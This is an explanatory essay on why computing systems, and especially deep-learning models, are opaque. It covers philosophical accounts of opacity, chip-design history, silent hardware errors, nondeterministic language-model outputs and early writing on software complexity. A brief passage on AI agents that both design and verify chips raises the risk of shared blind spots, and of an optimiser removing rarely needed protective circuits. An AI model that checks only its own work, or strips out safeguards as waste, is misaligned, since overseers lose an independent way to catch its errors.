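# Deep Learning as a Black Box: How Computing Became Opaque and What That Means for Explaining Model Outputs

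## What does it mean to call a computer system a black box?

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people know, but whose inner workings are hidden from them or too hard for them to understand. The term comes from engineering, and psychologists, economists and philosophers of science have also adopted it. In computing, it now most often describes deep learning, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots, image recognition and many medical and commercial predictions. A deep-learning system follows rules that a computer derived from examples, rather than rules written by a person, as older programs did. The philosopher Claus Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why such a system gives a particular output for a particular input, or why some models do so well on data not used to build them.

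The label "black box" seems odd for deep learning systems, because the companies that build them have all the code and every number inside them, and some publish all of it. Explaining what is hidden, and from whom, requires some vocabulary, the oldest of which describes boxes that were physically sealed.

### The sealed device

During the Second World War, engineers at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed radar amplifiers, receivers and filters in black-speckled enclosures, and the name "black box" probably spread from there. By the 1950s the black box had become a theoretical problem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the field's founders, described an engineer who is given a sealed box and must deduce what is inside by applying any voltage or shock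 to its input terminals and observing what happens at its output terminals. Ashby had practical cases in mind, such as deciding, without opening it, whether a faulty secret bomb-sight was worth sending back for repair.

The investigator has only a record of inputs and outputs over time, which Ashby called a protocol. His example was a device that had fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles a second; at 11.19 the experimenter pushes a switch marked K and the hum rises to 480. If enough entries show that the same input in the same state always leads to the same result, the investigator can draw up a table that predicts the box's behaviour. If the results vary, the investigator can look for a variable missing from the record, or settle for predicting averages.

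The investigator cannot get more information out of the protocol, the record of the box's inputs and outputs, than went into it, and that record does not settle how the box works. Two boxes can give the same results on every possible external test and still be built differently inside. Ashby's example was a circuit that must carry current only when two relays, which are electrically operated switches, are both energised. Two contacts in a row would do this, but so would an indefinitely large number of other arrangements, a result he credited to the mathematician Claude Shannon.

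People sometimes treat a system as a black box by choice. A software tester may check a program only by its inputs and outputs, even when the source code is available. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) point out in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that scientists also do this with models when they think the details don't matter for their purpose. A black box is a problem when someone wants to see how the system works and can't.

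### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

A system is opaque to a person who does not know or cannot follow its relevant workings. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system itself. It is useful to distinguish them because they require different remedies.

A computer system can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. For example, a bank may turn down a credit card application because of a score whose formula the scoring firm won't disclose, even though the formula might be a short sum that the applicant could check by hand. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, seems to be a black box of this kind. Doboszewski and Elder, drawing on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, class it as closed by ownership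 because its documentation indicates that complexity is not the obstacle to understanding it. Disclosure would open it, but whether anyone can compel disclosure is a legal question.

Lack of expertise is a more ordinary cause of opacity. An office worker inherits a spreadsheet full of nested formulas and has no idea what it does, but an accountant can read the same file without trouble. A course in spreadsheets would solve the office worker's problem.

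Opacity caused by complexity is different, because neither disclosure nor education removes it. The engineers of a phone app that groups photographs by face have the code, know the mathematics and can print out every number the program uses, but they still cannot state the rule by which it grouped two pictures of the same person. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel confines her analysis to this kind of opacity, which remains even for skilled people with full access.

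A single product can be opaque in all three ways. Secrecy may keep outside researchers from understanding a commercial chatbot, most of its users lack the expertise to understand it, and its complexity makes it opaque to the staff who built it. Publishing the chatbot's internal numbers would help outside researchers understand it, but only as well as the staff already do.

### Opaque to whom, and when

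All of this suggests that opacity is a relation between a system and a person, and the standard philosophical definition treats it as one. Paul Humphreys gave that definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), writing about scientific simulations such as climate models. A process is epistemically opaque (epistemic means "to do with knowledge") to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. Humphreys also defined a stronger form, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know all those elements, as when a computation has more steps than any human could examine.

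Whether a system is opaque depends on the person, which explains the difference between the accountant and the office worker. It also depends on the time, which is easier to overlook. A system that nobody understands this year may be less opaque next year because researchers have learned more about it, even if none of the numbers in it have changed.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that the phrase "epistemically relevant" leaves Humphreys with a dilemma. If we divide a climate simulation into a few large steps, such as the state of the atmosphere at each successive moment, every step is clearly relevant, but a scientist can know the outcome of each one, so the simulation is not opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart proposes to stop counting elements and instead call a method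 opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

Beisbart's version fits deep learning better. Anyone who has the model file can look up any step of the arithmetic, but doing so does not help much. Creel makes a related point about speed, which Humphreys had treated as part of the problem. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer happens too fast to follow, but a person can read the log afterwards. The obstacle is the size of the computation, since checking a long one line by line could take more than a lifetime. Even a reader with unlimited time might finish without understanding how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result.

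### Three things one can know about a program

If opacity comes in degrees, a person can know some things about a system and not others. A program that sorts a list of names can illustrate the three forms of transparency that Creel distinguishes.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the general procedure that turns inputs into outputs. The sorting program's algorithm might be to compare neighbouring names, swap them if they are in the wrong order, and repeat until nothing needs swapping. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, since a programmer can write the same algorithm in many languages and in many ways. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened when the program ran once, on a particular machine with a particular list.

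A person can have one of these without the others. Creel's example of a structural gap comes from the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomical project whose scientists used two standard software packages to compute the same quantity. They knew what the packages were supposed to calculate, but they found coding errors that other cosmologists had missed only when they compared the two sets of results. Her example of a gap at the level of the run comes from telescopes that fly on balloons, where powerful cosmic rays can flip individual bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the algorithm or the code would not reveal this fault, because both are correct.

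### What a neural network is

Deep learning uses neural networks, and the name promises more biology than it delivers. A neural network is a large calculation made up of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation, and it goes on to the next layer. One common choice of function leaves positive totals alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so that for a neuron with two inputs

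activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ the weights. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the total is 1.0 − 0.6, and the activation is 0.4. Change the second weight to −0.4 and the total falls to −0.2, so the activation is zero. The activations of the last layer are the network's output, for example a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". (Real networks usually add a constant to each total as well, which changes nothing here.)

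A network's weights stay the same once training is over, but each new input, such as a photograph, produces a new set of activations. "Deep" means only that there are many layers between input and output.

A network's weights are set by training, not chosen by hand. In the basic form of training, the weights start out more or less random. The training program gives the network an example whose right answer is known, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the output is from that answer. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight, whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The program repeats this cycle a very large number of times, each time with another example or batch of examples. A language model, the kind of network inside a chatbot, is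 first trained to predict how a piece of text continues.

Creel notes that a trained network involves two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. People wrote the learning algorithm and know it in full. Nobody wrote the learned algorithm, which exists as a long list of weights with no description of what it does.

This is how a system can be open and closed at once. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) grants that neural networks are, in a purely mathematical sense, "fully transparent": every weight is there to inspect, even where there are billions of them, and a computer can carry out the whole calculation. What people lack is a reading of that calculation in terms of the thing it is about, cousins or cats or tumours, that would show how the parts combine to yield the output. (Why the weights resist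 such a reading is a matter of dispute.)

Creel's levels make the gap more exact. Knowledge of the run is the easiest to get, since engineers can feed in a photograph and record every activation it produces. Functional transparency is missing because nobody can state the high-level rules the network learned in training. Structural transparency is less clear-cut. Duede (2023) argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* that networks lack it too, since it is unclear how the weights could be seen to implement rules that nobody has identified. Creel allows that in a smaller network a person can trace each neuron's response to the final classification, and so knows in a thin sense how the code realises the algorithm, though not why the classification succeeded. Duede also writes that identifying the rules is impossible, but Humphreys' reference to a time suggests the more careful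 claim that nobody has identified them so far.

### Explaining a model and explaining an output

When a network marks a patient's scan as suspicious, the patient wants to know why it marked that particular scan. A regulator deciding whether hospitals may use the network wants to know how it treats scans in general. Both want an explanation, but an answer to one may be no use to the other.

Creel insists that explaining single outputs is not enough to explain the whole program. Almost any program has some path that is easy to trace, even if it is only the one on which a faulty input immediately produces an error message, and it would be strange to call the program transparent for that reason. Someone who knows the general procedure, meanwhile, may not understand a single case until they also look at the input data. Doboszewski and Elder report that the philosopher Anders Søgaard separates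 both kinds of understanding from a third, which is knowing why training on a given set of examples gave the weights their values. Someone could understand everything a network does with a scan and still not know what in the training data made it work that way.

Patients, borrowers and chatbot users mostly see explanations of single outputs, which can be convincing but wrong about how the output was produced. Suppose a network reads a patient's records and diagnoses flu, and the accompanying explanation cites fever and aching muscles. A doctor would find that convincing. But if the network actually relied on the date of the visit, because most of the flu cases in its training data came from the winter, the explanation is false as an account of how it reached the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is right. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation describes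 the process that actually produced the output.

Faithfulness is hard to judge from outside, for the reason Ashby gave about relays. In winter, a rule based on symptoms and a rule based on the date may give the same diagnosis for nearly every patient, so a record of past diagnoses would fit either rule. An experiment can sometimes distinguish them. Someone could change the date on a record, leave the symptoms alone and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it does, the explanation that cited only fever and aching muscles was incomplete at best. If it does not, the date did not determine that patient's diagnosis, but many other mechanisms could still have produced it.

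## How did computer hardware become too complex for one person to inspect?

Engineers could inspect the first electronic computers by eye. In June 1948, engineers at the University of Manchester ran a program on an experimental machine nicknamed the Baby. Its memory held 1,024 bits as spots of electric charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. A second tube displayed the same pattern, so an operator could watch the memory change and read the answer as dots and dashes. Many later machines had panels of indicator lamps, one for each bit in a register (a small store for a number the processor is working on), and a switch that advanced the program one instruction at a time. If a lamp was on when it should have been off, an engineer could trace the wiring back to a faulty valve or circuit card and replace it.

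Once a whole processor was on one piece of silicon, nobody could replace a single part, but for a while the designers still knew every part. Intel's 4004, which went on sale in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the electrical switches that make up digital circuits. Its designers, Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, recalled in 1996 that three draftsmen drew the layout in coloured pencil at 500 times its real size. The chip measured 3 by 4 millimetres, so the drawing must have been about 1.5 by 2 metres. Federico Faggin did most of the circuit calculations with a slide rule, because Intel discouraged him from using its costly mainframe time. The first 4004s came back from the factory in December 1970 and didn't work at all. Faggin probed the circuit and within half an hour worked out that the factory had skipped a manufacturing step. The next batch worked, apart from two minor bugs that he soon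 diagnosed.

Faggin could work like this because a person could go through 2,300 transistors one at a time. The number of transistors then grew about fourfold with each major new design, according to *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel*, by Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who worked on Intel's design tools. The table gives the paper's figures, with a recent Nvidia AI chip for comparison, and shows how long it would take to look at each transistor for one second.

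| Processor | Year | Transistors | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 2,300 | 38 minutes |
| Intel 386 | 1985 | 275,000 | 3 days |
| Intel 486 | 1989 | 1.2 million | 2 weeks |
| Intel Pentium | 1993 | 3.1 million | 5 weeks |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 208 billion | 6,600 years |

Intel could not hire engineers as fast as its chips were growing. Whenever a task became too painful to do by hand, its engineers wrote or borrowed software to do it.

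### From a description to a layout

In the 1970s Intel's engineers designed chips from the bottom up. They drew the transistors first, and someone wrote a program to simulate the circuit only afterwards, if at all. With the 80286, released in 1982, they reversed the order and began with a register-transfer description, a text much like a computer program. It specifies what each register will hold after the next clock tick, given what the registers hold now, without describing gates, wires or voltages. For example, one line might specify that register C takes the sum of A and B if the "add" signal is on, and otherwise keeps its value.

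On the 80286, people still translated the text description of the chip into gates and transistors by hand. They then simulated both versions and compared them signal by signal at every clock tick. This was slow, and every design change meant updating both versions. Over the next two processors, Intel used software to do much of the translation, in a process called logic synthesis.

Synthesis first separates the parts of the description that store values from the logic that computes new ones, then simplifies that logic. For example, the description might call for a signal that is on when *a* and *b* are both on, or when *a* and *c* are both on. Built literally, that takes three gates, the small circuits that compute "and", "or" and similar operations. An equivalent circuit, which turns the signal on when *a* and at least one of *b* and *c* are on, takes two. The software makes many such substitutions,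 and the result may look nothing like what the engineer wrote. It then replaces each abstract gate with a standard cell, a ready-made arrangement of transistors from a library.

After that the software has to place the cells on the chip and connect them. There are far too many arrangements to try them all. For the 386, Intel used a program called TimberWolf, which a graduate student at Berkeley had written. It starts from some arrangement and moves cells around at random. Early on it accepts many moves that make the wiring longer, so as not to get stuck in a mediocre arrangement, and it becomes steadily stricter as it goes. A second program then draws the wires, and engineers check whether any signal arrives too late. *Reverse engineering standard cell logic in the Intel 386 processor*, a study based on photographs of the chip, reports that the software placed and connected 2,254 gates in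 seven weeks. One member of the team later said that management would have forbidden the use of a student's program if it had known. (The same study puts the 386 at 285,000 transistors, where Intel's engineers give 275,000.)

The only reason for any particular cell's position in such a layout was that the total came out short enough. On the 386, people stopped drawing the layout for most of the control logic, the irregular circuitry that directs the rest of the chip. For the 486, Intel's goal was "no manual schematic design", and software took the control logic from text to layout without anyone drawing the gates. Engineers still drew the datapath, the regular circuitry that moves and adds numbers, because they could make it denser and faster than the software could. Many engineers disliked the change. Gelsinger and colleagues describe designers who did not want to give up control of the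 details, and the standard cell library, which later chip designers would take for granted, was one of the more political projects in the company.

### Checking without reading

If nobody inspects the gates, engineers need another way to know that they are correct. Part of the solution was to divide the work into abstraction layers, levels of description that each let their user ignore the level below. Intel's engineers adopted a rule that every signal must settle before the next clock tick. Logic designers could then ignore voltages and delays and consider only whether the circuit computed the right values, while circuit designers made sure the signals settled in time. This made large designs possible, but it also meant that an engineer might know one layer well and little about the others, and software adds more layers on top.

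Engineers do much of the checking within a layer by simulation. Before the chip exists, they run test programs on its register-transfer description and compare the results with what the processor should do. When Gelsinger and colleagues wrote, this took more than 80% of the computing resources in Intel's design work. But simulation covers only the cases that someone tries, and a circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, far too many to test.

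Formal checking uses proof instead of trials. Intel used it on the Pentium to check whether the hand-drawn datapath circuits matched their register-transfer descriptions. Gadi Singer, a co-author of the Intel history, used software to extract a logical expression from each drawing, convert that expression and the original description into a canonical form, and compare the two. Any two expressions that compute the same thing have the same canonical form, so the two-gate and three-gate versions of the signal above would match. The comparison covers every input at once, without simulation.

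But a match shows only that the gates do what the description specifies, so any error in the description will also be in the gates. Intel hoped to prove more about whole processors, but Gelsinger and colleagues concede that this hope "did not fully materialize", so simulation remained the main check.

### What the checks missed

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, noticed that his Pentium computer made mistakes in division. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Intel traced the fault to missing entries in a table that the circuit used to work out successive digits of the answer. Testing had missed the fault because very few divisions used those entries. Intel took a charge of 475 million dollars to cover replacements, and the episode led the company to research ways to prove arithmetic circuits correct.

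Spectre and Meltdown, two families of security flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, were harder to anticipate because the affected chips computed the right results. To save time, a modern processor carries out instructions before it knows whether it will need them or whether the program has permission to run them. If it should not have run them, it discards the results. However, the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. A hostile program can detect these traces by timing reads from different addresses, and can use them to recover passwords and other secrets. The processors' published specifications covered the results of instructions but not these traces, so an engineer could have proved that a chip fully met its specification and still have missed the problem.

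A chip can also be faulty even if its design is correct. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Facebook, describes one such chip. Files were disappearing from a database, and after long debugging the engineers traced the problem to one core (an independent processing unit) of one processor. This core always returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, which is 156, although it computed 1.1⁵² correctly. The system therefore treated some files as empty and never wrote them out. The machine didn't crash, and its error logs were clean. To find the instructions responsible, the engineers had to work through 430,000 lines of machine-level code.

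Engineers call this silent data corruption, and companies that run very large numbers of machines find it at similar rates. Facebook's tests found hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. In an article on the reliability of its AI hardware, the company, now called Meta (2025), puts the rate at about one per thousand devices. At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, also estimate about 1,000 per million chips, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms. They regard these figures as a lower bound because the tests are not thorough. They also report that factory tests missed manufacturing defects of any kind in about 5,000 chips per million, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500.

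Google sends fewer than a tenth of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for analysis, choosing those that seem most worth studying. In 36% of those cases, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. Some of these chips may not have been defective, because engineers cannot always tell which chip in a group is to blame. Even so, faults are much harder to trace than when engineers could pull out a bad valve, because a fault may now appear only with certain data at a certain temperature and voltage.

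Silent hardware errors also get into AI models. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) paired fifteen machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent errors with healthy ones, and trained identical models on both machines in each pair with the same data. During initial training, the paired models usually scored about equally well, but their weights drifted apart. In later training on narrower tasks, some faulty machines caused sudden jumps in the model's error, which in some cases ruined the weights.

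Most of these errors look like ordinary numbers. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in an Nvidia data-centre chip for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* and found that only 1.01% of the silent errors gave an infinity or an invalid value that a simple check would catch. Running the same computation in exactly the same way on healthy hardware is a much better test, because it provides correct results for comparison. Ma and colleagues used this method, which let them attribute every difference between their paired models to the faulty machines.

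### Chips designed by AI

On the 486, software chose the gates and their positions, but people still wrote the description it started from. Software does more of the design on some recent chips. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University trained deep-learning systems to design radio chips, which send and receive wireless signals. Engineers usually assemble these chips from familiar parts, such as antennas and resonators. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* explains that Princeton's system instead treats the chip as a single structure and produces in hours a design that would take people weeks. Sengupta told The Engineer that the shapes look random: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports on a 2026 article in which he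 compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code.

Engineers can calculate from the laws of electromagnetism how one of these shapes will behave, then build it and measure whether it does. Sengupta's group has built prototypes, which outperformed the best conventional chips on bandwidth, power and efficiency. But the engineers lack an explanation of why this shape works when a slightly different one does not, which they would need to design the next one themselves.

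AI systems have also begun to write register-transfer descriptions for digital chips. In *Design Conductor* (2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin gave an AI agent a 219-word list of requirements for a processor. In twelve hours and without human help, the agent wrote the description, the tests and the corrections, and produced a complete layout ready for manufacture. The design has about the performance of a budget Intel processor from 2011. A follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), describes an agent that designed a chip for running AI models in 80 hours. Companies are adopting similar methods with more human involvement. OpenAI, for example, used AI to help design its Jalapeño chip and halved the usual development time, as Roach (2026) reports in *'This is how AI should be used'*.

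In *当AI开始设计芯片，错误将第一次被写进硅里* (roughly, "When AI starts designing chips, errors will be written into silicon for the first time"), HavenlonLabs (2026) argues that AI-assisted design is safe for now because AI only optimises, and its output must still pass fixed checks that it did not write. HavenlonLabs warns that the same AI might one day both design and verify chips, and then miss the same errors in both steps. It also warns that an optimiser may remove protective circuits that look like waste because they are needed only once in ten years.

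The first part of that argument is already out of date, at least for research projects, because the Design Conductor agent wrote its own tests four months before the article appeared. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes another project in which agents did both the design and the verification while a person set goals and approved the work. The warning about shared blind spots applies only partly, because Design Conductor compared its processor with Spike, an existing simulator for the same instruction set, and a misunderstanding of those instructions would probably have shown up as a mismatch. That check depends on other people having already defined and simulated the instruction set, so for a completely new kind of chip, someone would first need to write an independent reference.

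### One prompt, several answers

Hardware can change what a language model writes even when nothing is broken. Computers store most of a model's numbers with only a few digits of precision and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1, whose exact sum is 1.0043. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Any value between those two numbers has to round to one of them, and the halfway point is about 1.0039.

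- Small numbers first: 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Large number first: 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same result in this example.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it uses very long sums to compute a score for every possible token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference in the sums can change which one is higher, and all the text after that point may then be different.

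In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* measured how often this happens. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an openly available model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

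Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's answer to the same prompt can change depending on how busy the server is. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and for speed the software splits up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. When the researchers rewrote the relevant routines to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers in their test were identical. Many engineers had assumed that the answers varied because a chip performs thousands of calculations in parallel and the sums depend on which one finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a passage from Yuan and colleagues as an example of this view, and argues that it is mostly wrong in this case. The researchers repeated the same multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times, and the results were identical to the last bit.

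Making outputs consistent slows the software down. In one test the modified software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26, about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34% in another widely used system. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify a model's outputs, notes that the fix works only while the chip and the software stay the same. In models that send each token to one of several specialised sub-networks, other users' text can affect which sub-network handles a given token.

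Changing the equipment can considerably affect a model's measured accuracy. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, or about three problems. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on that test and was below half a percentage point on the others they report. A researcher who compares two models on a single run of such a test may therefore mistake an effect of the equipment for a difference between the models.

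These researchers could find the cause because multiplication and addition have right answers, which they could compare with the chip's output. Engineers can make similar comparisons at every level of a chip, checking the layout against the gates, the gates against the register-transfer description, and that description against the manual that defines each instruction. The researchers who tested neuroscience methods on the 6502, a 1975 processor, could judge the results because people already knew how that chip worked. Engineers have no such reference for a trained network's weights. They can show that rounding changed an answer from "Queens, New York" to "New York City", but they can't look up why the weights gave those two phrases such similar scores, or whether they should have.

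## When did software become too large for one person to understand?

People have complained for decades that they can't fully understand ordinary software, according to an essay in the cultural magazine *Eurozine*. In 2016 *The Verge* ran the headline "Deep learning is creating computer systems we don't fully understand", which implies that people fully understood the earlier ones. But in 1987 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum doubted that anyone could ever properly understand Globus, a program of about 10,000 lines that simulated the world economy. The average iPhone app in 2013 had about five times as many lines, the Firefox browser had about ten million, and Google's software had roughly two billion.

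At ten seconds a line, a person working full time could read Globus in less than a week, Firefox in about 14 years and Google's software in about 2,800. Length explains why nobody has read all of Google's code, but not why Globus was hard to understand. Weizenbaum thought large systems were hard to understand because they are the product of a history that is no longer available. Earlier writers had given different reasons.

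### Four early arguments

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, thought the problem was speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but warned that they might do so only after it had finished its task. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's main example was a checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who wrote it. But his argument also applies to a short, simple program that doesn't learn, if it acts before anyone has time to work through it.

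The Polish science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem made a stronger claim in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He imagined engineers building devices to regulate an economy or treat an illness without first working out a design, and he expected that nobody would know how these devices worked, mainly because nobody would need to. He also thought that very complex systems have no algorithm, by which he meant a repeatable procedure for predicting what the system will do next. A society, for example, may behave differently each time it meets the same situation. This describes ordinary software poorly, because a program is an algorithm and normally does the same thing again if it starts from the same state with the same inputs. Lem's imagined devices are more like programs learned from data.

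Marvin Minsky (1967), one of the founders of AI research, was writing about existing programs when he argued in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium* that experienced programmers write many small procedures that call on one another, rather than a single sequence of instructions. They have only a sketchy idea of when each call will happen. One of his examples was a program that looked for a way to ferry missionaries and cannibals across a river without the missionaries getting eaten. When the missionaries did get eaten, the program's author, Warren Teitelman, added a line that made the part of the program that measured progress reject certain positions. He could do this without knowing much about how that part worked. But if another change later stopped that part from running, the missionaries might get eaten again, and the programmer would have to guess why.

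A programmer in that situation can study the whole program or add another patch. Minsky thought that as half-understood patches pile up, the programmer "begins to hope instead of know". He expected this to get worse once several people could work on the same program from different terminals, because none of them would understand all of it. In that case "there isn't any one programmer", which was his answer to people who said that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do.

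Weizenbaum was more worried about what happens after the programmers leave. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he observed that teams spend years building a large system, and that most of the original members have left by the time anyone uses it. As a result, he argued, organisations make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and they can't change those rules because any substantial change is likely to break the system. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he added that such systems can therefore only grow.

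Weizenbaum thought that by 1972 many systems were already too large for one person to understand, including some operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's memory, files and devices. He probably meant systems like IBM's OS/360. Frederick Brooks, who managed its development, estimated that it took about 5,000 person-years of work between 1963 and 1966. If retracing all the decisions in it would take one person 5,000 years, then software had outgrown individual understanding about half a century before the headline in *The Verge*.

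Weizenbaum thought that at least one big program, Mathlab, was comprehensible. It did applied mathematics, so a user who thought one of its answers was wrong must either have found a programming error or disagreed with a particular mathematical theory, which they could look up. He contrasted Mathlab with the systems that selected bombing targets in Vietnam, which he described as patchworks of techniques with no theory behind them.

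### Opening the program and looking

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, were much more optimistic. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they wrote that "neither machines nor programs are black boxes", because people designed them and can open them up and look inside. If a program that searches for mathematical proofs gets lost among too many possible steps, a researcher can watch a few runs, read the program, find the flaw and try again, without running a hundred copies to establish the problem statistically.

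This worked well for the programs Newell and Simon had in mind, which small groups of researchers wrote to test an idea. The programmers were still around and knew what each program was supposed to show. Weizenbaum was describing systems with neither advantage, so both sides could be right about their own examples. Newell and Simon also didn't think reading a program was enough. They called every new program an experiment, and they opened it up to explain what they had seen it do.

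Their argument depends on design as well as access. *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* (Sudmann, 2018) begins with their remark and asks whether anyone can open deep learning in the same way. Anyone with the weights can look inside a neural network, but its rules were learned rather than designed.

### The code underneath

Someone who has read every line of a program still hasn't read most of the code that runs. Programmers write source code, and another program, a compiler, translates it into instructions for the processor. Programmers also use libraries, collections of code that other people wrote for common tasks such as opening an image or encrypting a message. According to the essay in Eurozine, even the simplest program relies on more outside code than it has of its own.

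Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that even a careful reader of source code could miss something important. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless example. The compiler for the C language is written in C, so programmers use each version to translate the next. Suppose they want it to accept a new symbol, \v, for a character whose code number is 11. They put the number 11 in the compiler's source code and translate it once. They can then replace the number with \v, because the working compiler already contains the 11 and will copy it into every later version. Someone could then read all of the source code without finding out where the number comes from.

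Thompson then explained how someone could use the same trick to hide an attack. An altered compiler could recognise the program that checks passwords and add a secret password to it. It could also recognise the source code of a compiler and add both alterations to the new compiler it produced. The attacker could then delete every trace from the source code, and the alterations would persist. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and noted that a similar attack could be hidden at lower levels, even in the instructions built into a processor.

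David A. Wheeler later worked out a countermeasure in his doctoral dissertation. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the output matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the source code accounts for everything in the suspect compiler, unless someone has tampered with both compilers in the same way. The investigator doesn't have to read any machine instructions, but someone still has to read the source code.

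In 2024 attackers nearly succeeded with a simpler version of the idea. They hid a back door in xz Utils, a free compression package that some Linux systems load indirectly when someone logs in remotely. Part of the malicious code was in the packaged release but not in the public source code. The back door reached test versions of several Linux systems before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why his logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

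### What written code still offers

Freund could investigate because people had written the software, and written software contains many clues about what its authors intended. Minsky's essay includes a small example, a program of about eight lines that calculates the square root of a number x. It starts with a guess of 1 and keeps replacing the guess with the average of the guess and x divided by the guess. Minsky used single letters for all the quantities. With descriptive names and fewer steps, the program looks like this:

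```
guess = 1
repeat
    guess = (guess + x / guess) / 2
    error = x - guess * guess
until error is between -0.001 and 0.001
print error
```

If x is 9, the program guesses 5, 3.4, 3.0235 and 3.0001, then stops because the last guess is close enough. But it prints about −0.0005, because its final line prints the error instead of the guess. Minsky's program has the same mistake, at least in the revised version of his essay, where the final line prints V instead of R. Anyone who knows what a square root is can correct the mistake, which is much easier to notice when the variables are named with words instead of single letters.

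Programmers also write comments in the code to explain why it does something, although they often forget to update them. They divide programs into modules, so that someone fixing the calendar doesn't have to read the email code. With a debugger, they can pause a program at any line and see the value of every named variable. Many teams also keep a record of who made each change and why, which preserves some of the history that Weizenbaum thought was lost.

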